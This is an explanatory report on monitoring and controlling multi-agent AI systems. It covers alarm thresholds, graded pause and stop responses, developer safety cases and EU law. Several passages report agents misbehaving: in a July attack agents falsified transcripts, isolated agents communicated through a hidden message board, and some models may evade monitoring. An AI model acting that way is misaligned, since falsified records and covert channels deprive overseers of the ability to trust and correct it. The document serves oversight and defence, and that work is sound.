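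One suggested way to allow for the difference between simulation and reality is to multiply the observed failure rate by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs leak and the factor is 5, the company should plan for 10%. The factor should be larger when the simulation is a poor match for the real system, but choosing it is a matter of judgement. Multiplying doesn't help when no simulated run fails, because five times zero is still zero. In that case the company can multiply an upper bound on the failure rate instead. If none of 100 runs leaks, the true rate in the simulation could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), and multiplying by 5 gives 15%. No factor can correct for a failure that the simulation makes impossible, such as a leak through a folder it doesn't include.

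### When is an alarm worth acting on?

Some failures will get past both the limits and the tests, so the company still needs monitors and a rule for acting on their alarms. Decision theory provides a simple one. Let *p* be the probability that the run really contains a problem, given the alarm. Let *c* be the cost of stopping a sound run and *b* the harm averted by stopping a bad one. On average, stopping gains *p* · *b* and loses (1 − *p*) · *c*, so it is worthwhile if

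*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose that stopping a sound run costs $50. If stopping a bad run prevents $5,000 of harm, the company should stop any run with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. If it prevents only $100 of harm, the threshold is about 33%. If 1% of runs were bad, an AgentForesight alarm might be right 20% of the time, which would justify stopping a run in the first case but not in the second.

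The harm averted can be much smaller than the harm predicted. If the stop comes in time in only half of the bad runs, *b* falls to $2,500 and the threshold rises to about 2%. The company's goal also matters, because acting on a correct forecast is more likely to prevent damage than to get the job done. Interruptions in the pilot by Vasudev and colleagues rescued few of the runs that were going to fail, while ProbGuard's strictest setting removed almost all unsafe runs, since an agent that has stopped can't do much harm.

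When an alarm goes off, the company can log it for later, question the agent about the suspicious step, slow the agent down, pause it until a person has looked, or stop it for good. The table shows invented costs and the risk above which each response becomes better than the milder one before it.

| Response | Cost in a sound run | Share of harm averted | Threshold if a leak costs $5,000 | Threshold if a leak costs $100 |
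|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $0 | 0% | – | – |
| Question | $2 | 30% | 0.13% | 6% |
| Slow | $5 | 50% | 0.3% | 13% |
| Pause | $15 | 80% | 0.7% | 25% |
| Stop | $50 | 100% | 3.4% | 64% |

The same formula gives these thresholds if *c* is the additional cost and *b* is the additional harm averted. Moving from a pause to a stop costs another $35 and averts another $1,000 of a $5,000 leak, so the threshold is 35/1,035, or 3.4%. The threshold was about 1% when stopping was the only response. Having a milder response available raises it because a pause already prevents most of the harm at less than a third of the cost of stopping.

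At a 20% risk of a leak, the company would stop the run if a leak cost $5,000 but only slow it down if a leak cost $100. The right response also depends on how the messages are sent. Slowing the sender helps if it writes to each shop separately, but does nothing if a single email goes to all 400. A pause costs more than $15 if the only reviewer already has 50 alarms to examine.

### Halting one agent while others depend on it

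In a team, the cost of stopping one agent includes the work lost by the agents waiting for it. If halting the reader leaves four other agents idle and raises *c* from $50 to $250, the threshold for a stop that averts $5,000 of harm rises from about 1% to almost 5%.

A badly chosen halt can also cause harm. If a monitor pauses the checker and the sender treats ten minutes without an objection as approval, the sender will email an unchecked draft. If the monitor instead halts the sender after 150 of 400 emails and the planner restarts the job from the beginning, 150 shops will receive the summary twice. The planner might also pass the remaining emails to another agent.

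Tomašev and colleagues therefore want operators to track every subtask an agent has delegated, so that a halt reaches those too. They also call for safe ways to resume work if an interruption turns out to be unwarranted. The feedback team would do well to block external email for all five agents first, then let each finish its current step, and save the joint state before investigating. A missing reply from a paused agent must never count as consent. When the team resumes, it should check whether files have changed during the pause and which shops have already received the summary.

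### How developers and researchers would divide the work

Several designs recommend stronger controls where failure would be worse, but they measure severity differently. Partnership on AI considers the stakes of the agent's actions, how easily people can reverse them, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. For example, it treats access to sensitive personal data as high-stakes and summarising content as low-stakes. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions has more affordances than one with a fixed workflow, and its failures are more likely to be subtle or to spread.

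These criteria fit the threshold rule fairly well. High stakes and irreversible actions increase *b*, and greater affordances make *p* harder to estimate. As with tiered monitoring, though, rating each agent separately can hide a risk. The writer would be rated low-stakes because it only summarises, even though the sender passes its text to 400 shops. The company can address this by rating agents that exchange data as a group, using the highest stakes and the least reversible action in the group.

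In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) explain that Google DeepMind treats the agents used inside Google as possible insider threats. Its roadmap has four levels of detection, based on how well a model could evade monitoring, and three levels of prevention and response, based on how much harm it could do. The company can review transcripts of low-risk, reversible actions after a delay and repair any damage, but it has to block especially dangerous actions, such as major cyberattacks, before they happen.

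DeepMind measures its system by coverage (the share of activity it monitors), recall and time to response. If problems are spread evenly across activity, a monitor with 90% coverage and 80% recall catches 72% of them. None of these measures counts false alarms. A monitor that immediately flagged everything would score perfectly on all three, so an operator who copied this scheme would also have to measure precision, the share of flags that are real problems.

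OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

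Such a safety case would have to cover how the developer contains and monitors the model and trains it to behave. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, a colleague outside the training team then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A discovery that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

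The automatic pause deals with alerts that nobody answers, so it would not have helped on June 27, when staff answered and let the evaluation continue. The rule about invalidated safety cases is more promising there, because a message board between supposedly isolated agents contradicts any claim that they are isolated. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The company also employs everyone who has a veto. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts the plan would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would be far better than current practice.

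By November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. Containment and monitoring matter most during training, when the company knows least about how the model behaves. However, continuous monitoring takes a lot of computing power. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

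Developers can also set fixed limits on their own pace. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. The company calls the waiting period experimental. Like a rate cap on emails, it applies even if no monitor has found anything wrong. Its value depends on what people check during those 14 days.

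### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including those that judge whether someone can repay a loan. A company cannot meet this requirement just by naming a person on an approval form if its agents propose more actions than that person can examine. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

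The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and to keep those models and their infrastructure secure. These duties begin once a provider places the model on the market. The July attack came mainly from an unreleased model, so the reporting duty may not have covered it.

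OpenAI's *frontier governance framework*, written to meet EU and Californian rules, mainly covers models the company has deployed externally. In some cases it also covers internal models, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and require companies to publish the traces of agents involved in an incident, including the engineers' instructions to the agents. Outside researchers could then check a company's account of the incident, although the company might first need to remove passwords and personal data from the traces.

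### Using reviews to correct limits and forecasts

If the shared-file leak happens despite all these precautions, the narrowest repair would be to ban the folder where the reader saved the phone numbers, but the agents might use another folder next month. OpenAI's repair in early July had this weakness. A better limit would target the harm itself by preventing any file with data from the customer table from reaching an agent that can write to outsiders. Before restarting the team, the company should have test agents try to get around the new limit in a sandbox.

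Reviews should also find limits that are too strict. If staff reviewed 1,000 held emails in a year at a cost of $15 each, and two contained personal data, the company spent $15,000 to avert $10,000 of harm. It could keep the approval step for emails with attachments or quotations and release the rest automatically. It should audit a random sample of the released emails.

The trace of the leak can help retrain the monitor, but only if the training data also includes safe runs in which agents shared harmless files. Otherwise the monitor may flag every shared folder as dangerous. The company should also keep some incidents out of the training data to test whether the new version recognises leaks it was not trained on.

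DeepMind has used delayed review in this way. Shah and Flynn report that a prototype reviewed a million tasks by coding agents and passed suspicious ones to people. The company used the findings to build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The monitor responds to problems such as accidental data deletion. Most flagged events occurred because agents misunderstood an instruction or were too eager to complete a task. In such cases, a clearer instruction may prevent more harm than a stricter block. Shah and Flynn do not say how often the live monitor is right. The data came from coding agents, so it may contain few failures that arise between agents.

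The costs in the threshold rule need correcting too. If the leak costs $20,000 instead of $5,000, the threshold for moving from a pause to a stop falls from 3.4% to 0.9%. Drills can show whether a pause averts 80% of the harm or whether the email has usually gone out before anyone responds.

All of this depends on records that the agents cannot alter. Agents in the July attack falsified parts of some transcripts, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend storage that lets software add records but not change them. The company should also record which version of each prompt, permission and monitor each run used. By Reid and colleagues' reasoning, changing any of the agents' prompts or tools creates an untested team, so even a correction from a careful review should go through the sandbox and a short pilot first.
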